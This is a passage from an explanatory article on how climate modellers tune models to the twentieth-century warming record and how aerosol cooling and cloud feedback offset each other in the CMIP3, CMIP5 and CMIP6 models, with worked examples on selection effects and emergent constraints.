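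The result depends on the assumed history of aerosol forcing, which is uncertain, and a sensitivity of 7 °C is extreme. A team offsetting a sensitivity of 4 or 5 °C would need less extra aerosol cooling and would presumably see a smaller mismatch in the middle decades. Still, the test suggests that compensation by aerosols should be recognisable in a simulated temperature curve, and researchers later looked for signs of it in the CMIP6 models.

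### One model with three different twentieth centuries

The Max Planck team knew it was changing the simulated warming. Modellers at GFDL, a US government laboratory in Princeton, found that ordinary cloud tuning could change the warming just as much, even when they were tuning for something other than warming.

Golaz, Horowitz and Levy (2013), in *Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, studied CM3, GFDL's first coupled model to include the effects of aerosols on clouds. They varied the average droplet radius at which cloud water begins to turn into rain. CM3 used 8.2 micrometres, and they built two alternative versions with 6.0 and 10.6, values taken from other GFDL models. A larger threshold delays rain and leaves more cloud, which reflects more sunlight, so they also adjusted how fast clouds dissipate and how readily water condenses on particles until each version again had the right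 energy balance.

The three versions had almost the same climate for 1981 to 2000. Their simulations of the years from 1860 to 2005 were very different.

| Version | Droplet radius at which rain begins (micrometres) | Twentieth-century warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| CM3w | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| CM3 | 8.2 | 0.22 |
| CM3c | 10.6 | About 0 |
| Observations | | 0.53 to 0.59 |

Each simulated value is an average of five runs. The spread arose because the cooling caused by aerosols' effect on clouds varied by up to 1.2 watts per square metre between versions. Tuning to the present-day energy balance had not restricted this cooling, because the balance depends on how much sunlight clouds reflect now, whereas the cooling depends on how much that reflection has changed since people began adding particles to the air. Golaz, Horowitz and Levy, in *Cloud tunings in a coupled climate model*, a conference abstract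 on the same experiments, concluded that simulated twentieth-century warming is "to a large degree, tunable".

The version that best matched the observed warming, with a threshold of 6.0 micrometres, had the least realistic clouds. Observations supported a larger threshold, and Golaz and colleagues considered 10.6 more desirable, but that value removed nearly all the simulated warming. They took this as a possible sign of compensating errors elsewhere in the model. A team that chose the threshold by its effect on the temperature curve would have picked 6.0 and hidden any such errors.

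GFDL did not do so. Golaz and colleagues ran these tests after the laboratory had fixed CM3's design, and the laboratory contributed the version with 0.22 °C of warming to CMIP5. CM3's developers had tried to anticipate the warming by choosing forcing and sensitivity together (see the table of US centres), but this had proved a poor guide to how the full model behaved.

Isaac Held (2016), a climate scientist at GFDL, wrote on the laboratory's website that modellers can often change a model's sensitivity by altering its convection and cloud formulas. They have to be careful, because clouds also affect winds, rainfall and the flow of energy. Held added that including the effects of aerosols on clouds had made it easier to produce different simulations of the twentieth century. A more complete model can be easier to fit to the record because it has another uncertain effect to adjust.

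### How selection can produce a match without intent

Models can also match the record without being adjusted to it if modellers react differently to good and bad results. Suppose four teams each build one of the four combinations of sensitivity and aerosol forcing from the earlier worked example. Two of the models reproduce the past warming of 0.7 °C, while the others warm by about 0.45 and 1.1 °C. If the teams with poor matches go back to work on their models and only the other two publish, the published models agree on the past and show a perfect trade-off between forcing and sensitivity.

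Modellers have good reason to rework a model that fails to reproduce the century's warming. Mauritsen and colleagues wrote in a 2012 paper, quoted by Curry (2016) in *Climate modelers open up their black boxes to scrutiny*, that such a model "would probably not see publication". They concluded that the warming had lost its value as a measure of a model's quality. They added that most other observations eventually lose this value too, because modellers who know the data inevitably take them into account when making decisions.

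Leaving out an effect can work in the same way. Mauritsen and Roeckner recall that the Max Planck team long saw little reason to add the effects of aerosols on clouds, because they were complicated and uncertain and the simulated warming already looked reasonable. If the model had warmed far too much, these effects would have looked like a promising addition. While preparing the CMIP5 model, the team had also decided not to change the parameters that it then thought would alter cloud feedbacks. Neither decision moved a parameter towards a target, but leaving out the aerosol effects helped preserve an existing match with the warming record.

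If modellers discard versions that warm too much, very sensitive models should be rarer than chance would produce. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to the extra heat lost per degree of warming, so an error that reduces this heat loss changes sensitivity more than an equal error that increases it. If a model's clouds reduce the heat loss from 1.3 to 0.7 watts per square metre per degree, its sensitivity rises from 3 to 5.6 °C, but if they increase the heat loss by the same amount, its sensitivity falls only to 2.1 °C. Random variation in how teams represent clouds should therefore produce a few models with very high sensitivities.

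Mauritsen and Roeckner estimated how many to expect by drawing random combinations of forcing and feedbacks, based on the values in existing models. The distribution fitted the CMIP3 and CMIP5 models reasonably well, except that those two generations lacked models at the high end. The team's own 7 °C version is one sensitive model that never reached the archive. Mauritsen and Roeckner caution that one case cannot show how common the practice is, that there may simply have been too few models to fill the high end, and that the assumption of random combinations may not hold there. Some CMIP6 models have higher sensitivities, which Mauritsen and Roeckner attribute to a change in the way many groups represent clouds outside the tropics.

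Schmidt and colleagues doubted that centres generally selected models for their match to the observed warming. When Sherwood asked whether any of the six US centres had ever discarded a working version because of its climate behaviour, they replied that they knew of no such case. They also noted that simulated warming varied widely among the CMIP5 models, which would be surprising if every centre rejected poor matches. CM3, which warmed by less than half the observed amount, supports their argument.

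But their reply about discarded versions is less reassuring than it sounds. The Max Planck team found an unacceptable sensitivity in an intermediate version and continued development until the problem was gone. A centre could do this repeatedly and still truthfully report that it had never discarded a workable model.

Schmidt and colleagues also noted that Kiehl's correlation can arise without tuning. Any group of models that reproduces the past warming must, arithmetically, show some trade-off between forcing and sensitivity, so the trade-off alone doesn't prove tuning. It is still unclear why so many models with different sensitivities ended up close to the record, though selection could explain part of this without any deliberate adjustment.

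### Should modellers tune to the record or hold it back?

Some centres in the 2014 survey regarded the warming record as a valuable constraint on a model, and others as an independent test that developers should not tune to. The centres that accepted it as a target disagreed about whether to match it by changing the forcing or the sensitivity.

*Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model to match 20th Century warming* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2015) argued that some tuning to the observed warming is practically unavoidable, because developers already know the result, and that they might often do better to tune explicitly. If a team tunes openly, readers can at least see what it changed and why, which they can't do if it quietly favours versions that match the record. A team that knows its model will fail to reproduce the past also has reason to fix it before using it to project the future.

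Deliberately changing a model's sensitivity also has scientific uses. Hourdin and colleagues suggested building models with very high or very low sensitivity that still match the observed warming, and running them in climates such as the last ice age. If such a model simulates the ice age badly, scientists have a reason to rule out its combination of sensitivity and aerosol forcing.

The argument for leaving the warming record out of tuning is that a test loses value when developers can adjust their model to pass it. RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists, explained that many groups don't tune to changes over time so that they can use them to evaluate the finished model. It also noted that scientists can observe other targets, such as the seasonal cycle, more precisely than the warming trend. Researchers have had to correct early twentieth-century temperatures for measurement errors,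 and a model tuned closely to the uncorrected figures would have been fitted to the errors too. Natural variation can also change a century's warming by about 0.1 °C in either direction, according to Hourdin and colleagues, so a model that matches the record more closely than that may be fitted to chance variation.

RealClimate was responding to a news article that quoted Held as saying "It's fair to say all models have tuned it". The blog replied that about half the groups in the survey kept such trends out of their tuning, although only 30 per cent had said they would not consider the warming at all. The dispute is partly about what counts as tuning. Many centres did not tune to the trend in the sense of changing parameters to match it, but far fewer could say so if tuning includes continuing to develop a model until its warming looks acceptable.

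Sherwood raised another danger, that modellers who can control sensitivity may steer their models towards the answer they expect, even if it is wrong. Schmidt and colleagues disagreed. They saw no evidence that results were converging more than shared physics would explain, and they expected a model's overall behaviour to become harder to tune as cloud formulas grew more complex. The Max Planck case gives each side some support. Changing one parameter could remove most of a 3.5 °C increase in sensitivity, but the team then needed many more experiments to keep that reduction without making the simulated sea ice and tropical rain worse.

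The team had also aimed for a sensitivity of 3 °C, the best-known estimate of Earth's sensitivity since 1979. Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledged that this might cause concern, but answered that their real aim was to match the temperature record and that sensitivity was only a means of doing so. Even so, the model's sensitivity of 2.8 °C is not independent support for an estimate near 3 °C.

A modelling centre that wanted to hold back the warming record would have to keep it out of the final round of parameter changes, and also out of its limits on aerosol forcing, its choice of components and its decision about when a model is ready. Few centres could show that they had done all this, so tuning to the record openly is more practical for most of them, provided they publish what they did.

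CMIP5 did not require modelling groups to document how they tuned their models. Hourdin and colleagues suspected that modellers saw tuning as engineering unworthy of a scientific paper, or feared that describing it would help people who reject climate projections. For CMIP6, they asked each group to publish its tuning targets, how far it had used the observed warming trend, and any adjustments it had made to forcing or feedbacks. They also asked groups to report each parameter they had pushed to its limit to fix a particular fault.

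## Did the compensation persist in later climate models?

Modelling groups may not remember or disclose all of their tuning, but researchers can also look for compensation in the finished simulations by checking whether the more sensitive models still have weaker forcing. They have repeated Kiehl's comparison for CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. The relation between forcing and sensitivity weakened in the later phases, but in CMIP5 it remained strong among the models that reproduced the observed warming. In CMIP6 it reappeared as a trade-off between two effects of clouds.

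### CMIP3: together in the past, apart in the future

Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, divided the twentieth-century warming of eleven CMIP3 models into the part that forcing would have caused alone, the part that feedbacks added, and the part lost because heat went into the ocean. In simplified form,

warming = (forcing + feedback × warming − heat uptake) ÷ P,

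where P is the extra heat that a planet radiates for each degree simply because it is hotter.

On average, forcing contributed 0.34 °C and feedbacks 0.41 °C, while heat uptake subtracted 0.13 °C. The total was about 0.6 °C, compared with an observed 0.67 °C. Models often reached similar totals in different ways. Two models from NASA's Goddard Institute warmed by 0.49 and 0.51 °C, but forcing contributed 0.19 °C in the first and 0.28 °C in the second, and stronger feedbacks in the first made up most of the difference.

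Crook and Forster measured sensitivity by the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 per cent a year. The transient response is lower than the equilibrium sensitivity because the ocean is still warming at that point. The model that warmed least over the twentieth century, by 0.43 °C, had a fairly high transient response of 2.0 °C, while the one that warmed most, by 0.87 °C, had a response of only 1.5 °C.

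Crook and Forster found a correlation of −0.30 between the forcing contribution and the transient response after leaving out one model with unusually strong heat uptake. This is weaker than the −0.5 Knutti had reported, and with only ten models it could easily be due to chance.

For the twenty-first century, the correlation changed sign, to +0.36. The emissions scenario specified how much sulphur people would emit, but each modelling group decided whether to include other aerosols and aerosol effects on clouds. Differences in aerosol forcing, which had reduced the spread among the models' simulations of the past, increased the spread among their projections.

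A model's skill at reproducing the past was unrelated to its transient response or its future warming, so giving more weight to the models that fitted the record best would not have improved the projections. Crook and Forster thought this skill mostly reflected how well a group had tuned its model, given the forcings it had included.

### CMIP5: a weak relation overall and a strong one among the matches

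Forcing is hard to compare across models because groups do not always calculate it in the same way. Forster, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating adjusted forcing and model spread for historical and future scenarios*, inferred it for 23 CMIP5 models from the energy balance,

N = F − αT,

where N is the rate at which the planet gains heat, F the forcing, T the warming and α the extra heat lost per degree. They first took α from the experiment that suddenly quadruples carbon dioxide, by plotting N against T as the planet warmed and measuring the slope. They then calculated F for each year of the historical simulation. A model that gains 0.6 watts per square metre after 1 °C of warming, with an α of 1.1, must have a forcing of 1.7, which was also the average for 2003.

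They compared this forcing with sensitivity and fitted the inverse curve Kiehl had proposed. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forcing that the curve explains.

| Models | R² |
|---|---|
| Kiehl's models | 0.50 |
| CMIP3 models, from Knutti's data | 0.24 |
| All CMIP5 models | 0.19 |
| CMIP5 models with a realistic warming trend | 0.74 |

The value for all CMIP5 models is not statistically significant. The last row covers only models whose warming trend from 1906 to 2005 was within the uncertainty of the observations, roughly 0.6 to 0.9 °C. The relation among these models closely followed Kiehl's curve. Most of the other models had stronger forcing and warmed too much.

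Forster and colleagues saw no sign that groups had adjusted aerosols to match the temperature record. Simulated warming by 2003 ranged from 0.3 to 1.8 °C, and widespread tuning should have made that range narrower. The team also reasoned that a group choosing its forcing to match past warming would have to allow for the delay caused by the ocean, so forcing should correlate more strongly with the transient response than with equilibrium sensitivity. Instead, the correlation was weaker for the transient response (−0.11) than for equilibrium sensitivity (−0.41), and neither was significant.

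Some compensation also arose without aerosols. Clouds adjust within days to an increase in carbon dioxide, which changes the forcing. In CMIP5, the more sensitive models tended to have a smaller forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, which would have brought the models' historical simulations closer together even if every group had used the same aerosols. *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks* reports a similar compensation between forcing and cloud feedback in CMIP5 but a weak relation in the opposite direction in CMIP6, which helps explain why the later models' sensitivities spread so widely. The result depends on how researchers define the forcing.

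As in CMIP3, differences in sensitivity mattered more later. Under a moderate emissions scenario, forcing explained 49 per cent of the variation in the models' warming by 2010, more than feedbacks did. By 2095, feedbacks explained the largest share, 42 per cent.

### CMIP6: a trade-off inside the clouds

Two studies of the next generation of models, CMIP6, reached opposite conclusions. Smith, Kramer and colleagues (2020), in *Effective radiative forcing and adjustments in CMIP6 models*, compared 17 models using an experiment designed to measure aerosol forcing. The forcing ranged from −0.63 to −1.37 watts per square metre and was uncorrelated with climate sensitivity. They concluded that there was "little evidence" of modelling groups systematically tuning either quantity to reproduce past warming. Meehl and colleagues (2020), in *Context for interpreting equilibrium climate sensitivity and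 transient climate response*, found that the more sensitive CMIP6 models tended to have stronger aerosol cooling.

In *Compensation Between Cloud Feedback and Aerosol-Cloud Interaction in CMIP6 Models*, Wang, Soden and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation for the disagreement. They studied 30 models with sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, seven of them above the CMIP5 maximum of 4.7 °C. They compared how clouds respond to warming with how clouds respond to aerosols, rather than with total forcing.

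In a historical simulation both responses happen at once, so Wang and colleagues had to separate them:

aerosol effect through clouds = total cloud effect − (cloud response per degree × warming).

The total comes from the historical simulation, and the cloud response per degree comes from an experiment in which only carbon dioxide rises, by 1 per cent a year. For each model, the study compared the average aerosol effect over 1950 to 2000 with the cloud feedback in the quadrupling experiment.

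Models with stronger cloud feedback also had stronger aerosol cooling through clouds (r² = 0.60), and cloud feedback was correlated with climate sensitivity (r² = 0.69). In the nine models with the strongest feedback, clouds had a net cooling effect during the late twentieth century, although they strongly amplify warming from carbon dioxide. In the nine with the weakest feedback, aerosols barely changed the clouds' effect on the energy balance. The direct effect of aerosols on sunlight differed much less between the groups and was slightly stronger in the models with weak feedback.

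Most of the models that Kiehl and Knutti studied left out the effects of aerosols on clouds, so the trade-off in those models mainly involved the direct effect of aerosols. By CMIP6, both the extra warming and the cooling that offset it came from clouds.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the correlation. First, four of the nine models with the strongest feedback came from one centre, so the result might have reflected a single family of models. Wang and colleagues got much the same result, however, using one model per centre. Second, their formula subtracts the cloud response to warming, so overestimating that response in some models would make their aerosol cooling appear stronger as well. But their estimates agreed closely with those from a separate method that Smith and colleagues had used, so such an error is unlikely to explain the whole relation.

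### What sorting models by their fit does to a correlation

Wang and colleagues then split the 30 models in half by how closely their warming matched the observations. The r² value rose to 0.83 among the 15 closest models and fell to 0.17 among the other 15.

A hypothetical set of nine models shows why selecting models by their fit would produce such a split. Each model has a different combination of weak, medium or strong cloud feedback and weak, medium or strong aerosol cooling. Across all nine, the two properties are uncorrelated. Only the three models in which the two strengths are equal reproduce the observed warming, and among those three the correlation is perfect. Among the other six it is weak and negative.

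Now suppose two groups find their results unacceptable and never publish them. One group's model has strong feedback and weak aerosol cooling, so it warms far too much, and the other's has the opposite combination. The seven published models now show some relation between feedback and aerosol cooling overall. The relation is perfect among the models that match observed warming and absent among the rest.

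| r² between cloud feedback and aerosol cooling | All models | Matching the record | Not matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine imaginary models | 0 | 1 | 0.25 (reversed) |
| Seven, after the two worst drop out | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues' 30 models | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The seven imaginary models show the same pattern as the real ones. But a strong relation among the matching models is weak evidence of tuning, because it appears even in the first row, where nobody tuned or discarded anything. Forster and colleagues found a strong relation among the CMIP5 models with realistic trends and hardly any across the full set. That result could have arisen without any tuning or discarding, so their conclusion that groups had not adjusted their aerosols is reasonable.

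However, sorting finished models cannot create a relation across the whole set, so the r² of 0.60 for all 30 CMIP6 models needs another cause. Groups may have tuned their models to the record or reworked versions that didn't match it, or cloud physics may link the two effects.

The split also helps reconcile the two earlier studies. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the models Smith and colleagues used fit the observed warming less well, and the relation is weak among such models. The relation would be clearer in a sample with more models that fit well, as Meehl and colleagues found.

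Whether compensation appears probably also depends on which quantities are compared. *Recent Advances in the Observation and Modeling of Aerosol-Cloud Interactions*, a 2025 review, lists total aerosol forcings of −1.48 watts per square metre for the Chinese model BCC-ESM1 and −1.50 for the American model CESM2. Their sensitivities are 3.3 and 5.2 °C. The totals show no trade-off, but clouds account for only −0.69 in BCC-ESM1 and −1.65 in CESM2. CESM2 also has the stronger cloud feedback, at 0.96 watts per square metre per degree compared with 0.52. Comparing total forcing with sensitivity, as Smith and colleagues did, can hide this kind of compensation between cloud forcing and cloud feedback.

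### Two hemispheres in place of one average

Greenhouse gases warm both hemispheres, but most industrial aerosols are in the north. A model that offsets strong greenhouse warming with strong aerosol cooling can therefore match the global average and still get the distribution between north and south wrong.

The two models in the earlier example had sensitivities of 2 and 4.5 °C, and both reproduced 0.7 °C of past warming. Suppose three quarters of the aerosol forcing falls on the Northern Hemisphere and each hemisphere warms independently.

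| | Less sensitive model | More sensitive model |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol forcing, global average (W/m²) | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Total forcing, north (W/m²) | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| Total forcing, south (W/m²) | 2.3 | 1.95 |
| Warming, north (°C) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Warming, south (°C) | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Warming, global average (°C) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The north warms 0.2 °C less than the south in the less sensitive model and 0.7 °C less in the more sensitive one. Real hemispheres exchange heat, which narrows these gaps, and the north has more land, which warms faster than ocean. Both models would need the same kinds of correction, so the difference between them should remain, though it would be smaller.

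Wang and colleagues applied this test to the nine CMIP6 models with the strongest cloud feedback and the nine with the weakest. The two groups had similar global temperatures, broadly consistent with observations. But their temperature contrasts between north and south differed significantly from 1950 to 2000, and the models with strong feedback warmed more in the south than in the north. The observed contrast was closer to that of the models with weak feedback and weak aerosol cooling.

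The extra cloud feedback in the sensitive models comes mainly from low clouds over the southern oceans, so it adds warming in the south, while aerosols reduce warming in the north. These two errors offset each other in the global average but add up in the temperature contrast between the hemispheres.

The test is evidence against combining strong feedback with strong aerosol cooling. It doesn't rule out high sensitivity, because a sensitive model with weak aerosol cooling might reproduce the contrast. Such a model would probably warm too much globally, so the case against high sensitivity requires observations of both the contrast and global warming. Wang and colleagues compared group averages, and a single model may differ from its group. They saw their result as consistent with that of Brunner and colleagues, who found that the CMIP6 models closest to observations since 1980 tend to project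 less future warming.

### Too cold in the middle of the century

Compensation can also fail during part of the historical record. The Max Planck team's two-layer test suggested that a very sensitive model whose warming was limited by aerosols would be too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s, and Mauritsen and Roeckner saw this pattern in several highly sensitive CMIP6 models. Flynn and Mauritsen (2020), cited by Smith and colleagues, found that CMIP6 models on the whole showed less warming until 2000 than both CMIP5 models and observations, despite their higher sensitivity.

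*The role of anthropogenic aerosols in the anomalous cooling* (2021) examined this cold period by comparing historical simulations with and without human-made aerosols in six CMIP6 models. The effects of aerosols on clouds accounted for 64 to 87 per cent of each model's energy-balance response to aerosols. These effects were also the main source of differences between the models, chiefly through changes in the amount of cloud. The study cites an experiment in which lowering aerosol emissions in another model, HadGEM3-GC3.1, brought its simulated temperatures closer to the record.

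The cold period is evidence against close tuning to the whole temperature curve, because a group that had tuned its model to every decade would presumably have noticed decades of excessive cold. It is still compatible with looser tuning to the century's total warming. Wang and colleagues judged each model's fit by subtracting the average temperature of 1880 to 1909 from that of 1990 to 2014, so a model could be far too cold in 1970 and still be among their 15 best matches.

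### Could cloud physics link the two effects without tuning?

Knutti had suggested that cloud formulas might link aerosol cooling to climate sensitivity without anyone choosing the forcing. Wang and colleagues considered a similar link, and whether uneven warming of the hemispheres might change the winds that carry aerosols. They found no evidence for either in the 30 models, but the comparison was poorly suited to finding any, because the models differ in many ways at once and their developers had all seen the temperature record.

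A better test is to vary one model's cloud settings without regard to past warming. Gettelman, Eidhammer and colleagues (2024), in *The Interaction Between Climate Forcing and Feedbacks*, did this with 263 versions of CAM6, the atmosphere component of CESM2, varying 45 settings across plausible ranges. They ran each version under present conditions, with the sea surface 4 °C warmer, and with 1850 aerosol emissions. These short runs used prescribed sea temperatures, so they did not simulate past warming and could not be tuned to match it. The versions with stronger aerosol cooling still tended to have a stronger cloud feedback. The settings for rain formation, the loss of cloud ice and the strength of deep convection affected both the cooling and the feedback.

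Song, Werapitiya and colleagues (2025), in *Radiative and Precipitation Processes Make it Easier to Match the Temperature Record*, used the same set of versions to work out how rain could create the link, concentrating on clouds at latitudes of 50 to 80 degrees. Their explanation starts from precipitation efficiency, the rainfall a cloud produces divided by the water it holds. The large-scale circulation largely determines how much rain must fall, so a version with less efficient clouds needs more cloud water to produce that rain, which makes its clouds thicker.

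Thick clouds already reflect so much sunlight that extra water hardly brightens them. Aerosols add water to these clouds by making it harder for rain to form, but this adds little cooling. Warming also adds water, which increases reflection enough to weaken the cloud feedback or even make it negative. A version that rains efficiently has thinner clouds. Extra water from aerosols brightens them considerably, but warming adds little water, so that version has both strong aerosol cooling and a strong cloud feedback.

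Feng and colleagues tested the same process directly by changing the rate at which cloud water turns into rain in two climate models. Faster conversion came with a stronger aerosol effect. It also made precipitation more efficient outside the tropics, so clouds there gained less water as the planet warmed, and the cloud feedback became more positive. Wang and colleagues had looked for this link but had not found it.

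Other experiments suggest that the link depends on which process a modeller changes. *Larger cloud liquid water enhances both aerosol indirect forcing and cloud radiative feedback* (2024) describes two models in which researchers altered the formulas for cloud ice. The versions with more liquid water had stronger aerosol cooling and a stronger cloud feedback, whereas in Song and colleagues' explanation more liquid water weakens both. The cooling and feedback compensate for each other in both accounts, but opposite changes in liquid water strengthen them. In GFDL's earlier tests of CM3, delaying rain strengthened the aerosol cooling so much that the twentieth-century warming nearly vanished, and any change in feedback was far too small to compensate.

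CAM6 also has weaknesses of its own. Its cloud water responds more strongly to aerosols than that of most CMIP6 models, and it has no explicit formula for how clouds evaporate when dry air mixes into them. Song and colleagues argue that thick clouds limit the response in other models too, because many use similar formulas for rain.

If the link is real, it changes how much we can infer from a match with past warming. Song and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of aerosol forcing and cloud feedback from the ranges the IPCC considers plausible, and used a simple climate model to calculate the warming for each pair. They did this once with the two properties unrelated, once with a link that made them compensate for each other, and once with a link that made them reinforce each other. They kept the pairs that gave between 0.95 and 1.20 °C of warming by 2011–2020.

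With compensation, 42 per cent of the pairs passed, compared with 28 per cent when the properties were unrelated and 24 per cent when they reinforced each other. Compensation gave the narrowest range of warming for 2100 before this selection but the widest after it, because the temperature record ruled out fewer of the compensating pairs. A physical link that made the properties compensate would therefore let more models match the past without tuning, but each match would be less informative about the future. Most compensating pairs still failed, so a group whose model had such a link could still have reason to adjust it.

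The CMIP6 correlations cannot distinguish this explanation from tuning. In the example with nine imaginary models, the same seven would remain whether cloud physics ruled out the two most mismatched combinations or modeling groups discarded them. The experiments with CAM6 and the other models show that some compensation can appear without tuning, and the Max Planck team's account shows that at least one group tuned its model to the record. Cloud physics and tuning probably both contributed to the pattern in CMIP6, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

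CMIP7 should provide a more complete set of models for the comparison. Smith and colleagues had forcing results for only 17 CMIP6 models, and E3SM, which had not run the aerosol experiment, probably had a stronger aerosol forcing than any of them. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) adds the historical simulation and experiments that measure forcing to the core set that every participating group must run. Researchers will then be able to compare forcing, sensitivity and past warming without depending on which groups volunteered. To separate tuning from cloud physics, they would also need to know which model versions each group rejected and why.

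## When does agreement on a tuned quantity carry over to another?

Whether climate models agree on past warming because of cloud physics, tuning, or both, people mostly use them to learn something else, such as how much the planet will warm by 2100. Agreement on past warming helps predict future warming only to the extent that the two were correlated across the models before tuning, and the correlation has to be strong to help much.

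### How much a correlation narrows the spread

Suppose many teams have built models that differ in uncertain settings, such as the strength of aerosol cooling, but have not yet tuned them. Each model produces a value y for the quantity the teams will tune and a value z for one they won't. The standard deviations σ<sub>y</sub> and σ<sub>z</sub> measure how much y and z vary across the models, and the correlation ρ measures how closely they vary together. A model's y determines its z exactly if ρ is 1 and doesn't help to predict it if ρ is 0.

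Now plot z against y, with one point for each model, and draw the best straight line through the points. Its slope is ρσ<sub>z</sub>/σ<sub>y</sub>. Each model's z is the sum of what the line predicts and a remainder:

z = average z + (ρσ<sub>z</sub>/σ<sub>y</sub>) × (y − average y) + remainder.

The remainder is uncorrelated with y, so the variances of the predicted part and the remainder add up to σ<sub>z</sub>², the variance of z. The predicted part has a variance of (ρσ<sub>z</sub>/σ<sub>y</sub>)² × σ<sub>y</sub>² = ρ²σ<sub>z</sub>², which leaves (1 − ρ²)σ<sub>z</sub>² for the remainder.

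Finally, keep only the models whose y equals the observed value. The line predicts the same z for all of them, so they differ only in the remainder:

variance of z after tuning = (1 − ρ²) × variance of z before tuning.

*A hierarchical statistical framework for emergent constraints* (Bowman, Cressie and colleagues, 2018) derives the same expression for predicting the future climate from the present one. A graph shows the standard deviation rather than the variance, and the standard deviation shrinks only by the factor √(1 − ρ²).

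| Correlation ρ before tuning | Variance of z removed | Narrowing of the spread of z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 86% |

If the correlation between y and z across models is 0.5, perfect agreement on y leaves the models disagreeing about z almost as much as before. Halving the spread in z takes a correlation of about 0.87.

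The derivation assumes that the points scatter around a straight line and that y and z follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, so that the scatter is equally wide at every value of y. It also assumes that the tuned models match the target exactly and that teams tune by selection, keeping only the models that already match.

Climate sensitivity fits the bell curve poorly because its distribution has a long tail of high values. Knutti and Hegerl showed this in *The equilibrium sensitivity of the Earth's temperature to radiation changes* (2008). The tail arises because errors in feedbacks raise sensitivity more easily than they lower it. A single value of ρ can therefore understate the remaining disagreement among the most sensitive models.

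An inexact target weakens the effect of tuning. If measurement error makes the true value of y uncertain, Bowman and colleagues show that ρ² must be divided by 1 + σ<sub>e</sub>²/σ<sub>y</sub>², where σ<sub>e</sub> is the standard deviation of the error and σ<sub>y</sub> is that of the models' original y values. When the two are equal, a correlation of 0.9 narrows the spread of z by only 23 per cent.

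Their own example shows the rule working under good conditions. Northern land reflects less sunlight as its snow melts, and models differ in the size of this loss per degree of warming. Across 25 CMIP5 models, the loss per degree between April and May correlates at 0.86 with the loss per degree between the late twentieth and late twenty-first centuries. The same snow and vegetation control both. The error in the observed spring value is only about a sixth of the models' spread, so matching that value narrows the spread of the long-term response by about 47 per cent. Climate scientists call such a relation an emergent constraint when they combine it with an observation to narrow a prediction.

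### Why the mix of causes matters

Climate sensitivity and aerosol cooling are two large sources of uncertainty in both past and future warming. In a simplified version of the problem, the correlation between past and future warming depends on the mix of greenhouse gases and aerosols.

Let s be the amount by which a model's sensitivity raises its past warming above the average, and c the amount by which its aerosol cooling lowers it. Suppose that s and c vary independently across the untuned models and by equal amounts. Past warming then differs between models by

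y = s − c.

For future warming, let w be the weight of aerosols compared with greenhouse gases, relative to their weight in the past. If w is 1, the mix is unchanged, and if w is 0, aerosols no longer matter. Measured on the same scale, future warming differs between models by

z = s − wc.

Tuning gives every model the same value of s − c, so a model with a higher s must also have a higher c. This produces the trade-off Kiehl found. Substituting for c in the second equation shows that the tuned models' values of z differ only through the term (1 − w)s, so their remaining disagreement is proportional to how far the mix has changed.

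| Weight of aerosols in the future, w | Correlation between past and future warming | Narrowing of the spread of future warming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same mix as in the past) | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 68% |
| 0 (aerosols no longer matter) | 0.71 | 29% |

If the mix of greenhouse gases and aerosols stays the same, errors in a model's climate sensitivity and aerosol cooling that cancelled in the past also cancel in the future, so they don't affect its projected warming. Once aerosols stop mattering, most of the disagreement between models returns, although tuning still rules out some extreme sensitivities because they would have needed equally extreme aerosol cooling to match past warming.

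### Knutti's simulations

Knutti examined this with Bern2.5D, a climate model of intermediate complexity that is simple enough to run many times. The simulations varied climate sensitivity between 1 and 7 °C and scaled the aerosol forcing history by a constant factor, with ocean settings fixed. They ran to 2100 under A2, a high-emissions scenario.

From this large collection, Knutti chose a set of simulations resembling the CMIP3 models, with an average sensitivity of 3.2 °C and an average total forcing of 1.8 watts per square metre. Sensitivity and forcing were uncorrelated in this set. In a second set, they had a correlation of −0.5, as in CMIP3, which narrowed the range of simulated temperatures by about 20 per cent and barely changed the average. In a third set, the correlation was −0.8, and the range was less than half as wide in the twentieth and early twenty-first centuries.

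These correlations link two properties of the models and result from matching the target, whereas the formula's ρ links two results before any matching. Under the simplified equations, if sensitivity and forcing matter equally, correlations of −0.5 and −0.8 should narrow the range of past warming by 29 and 55 per cent respectively, which is broadly what the simulations gave. A trade-off as loose as the one in CMIP3 therefore makes models agree somewhat better on past warming, but it cannot account for very close agreement.

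By 2100 the correlation made little difference, even at −0.8. Greenhouse forcing was by then much larger than aerosol forcing, so warming depended mainly on sensitivity, and a correlation between sensitivity and forcing doesn't in itself limit how widely sensitivity varies. Knutti expected projections for the next few decades to be insensitive to the size of the aerosol forcing as long as the ratio of sulphate to greenhouse forcing stayed similar, which is the case where w stays close to 1. (Sulphate particles, which form from sulphur pollution, are a major cooling aerosol.)

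### Adding the aerosol cooling that models had left out

Most CMIP3 models left out the effects of aerosols on clouds, and their direct aerosol forcing was typically about −0.5 watts per square metre. Models that included the cloud effects estimated total aerosol forcing at around −1.5, with a range extending beyond −2.5. Knutti therefore tested how well the models would match past warming if the missing cooling were real.

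Strengthening the aerosol forcing by 0.5 watts per square metre was enough to cause a mismatch with the observations. Strengthening it by 1.0 reduced the simulated twentieth-century warming to about half the observed amount. The future warming trends stayed similar in both cases, so a model can miss the target and still give much the same projection.

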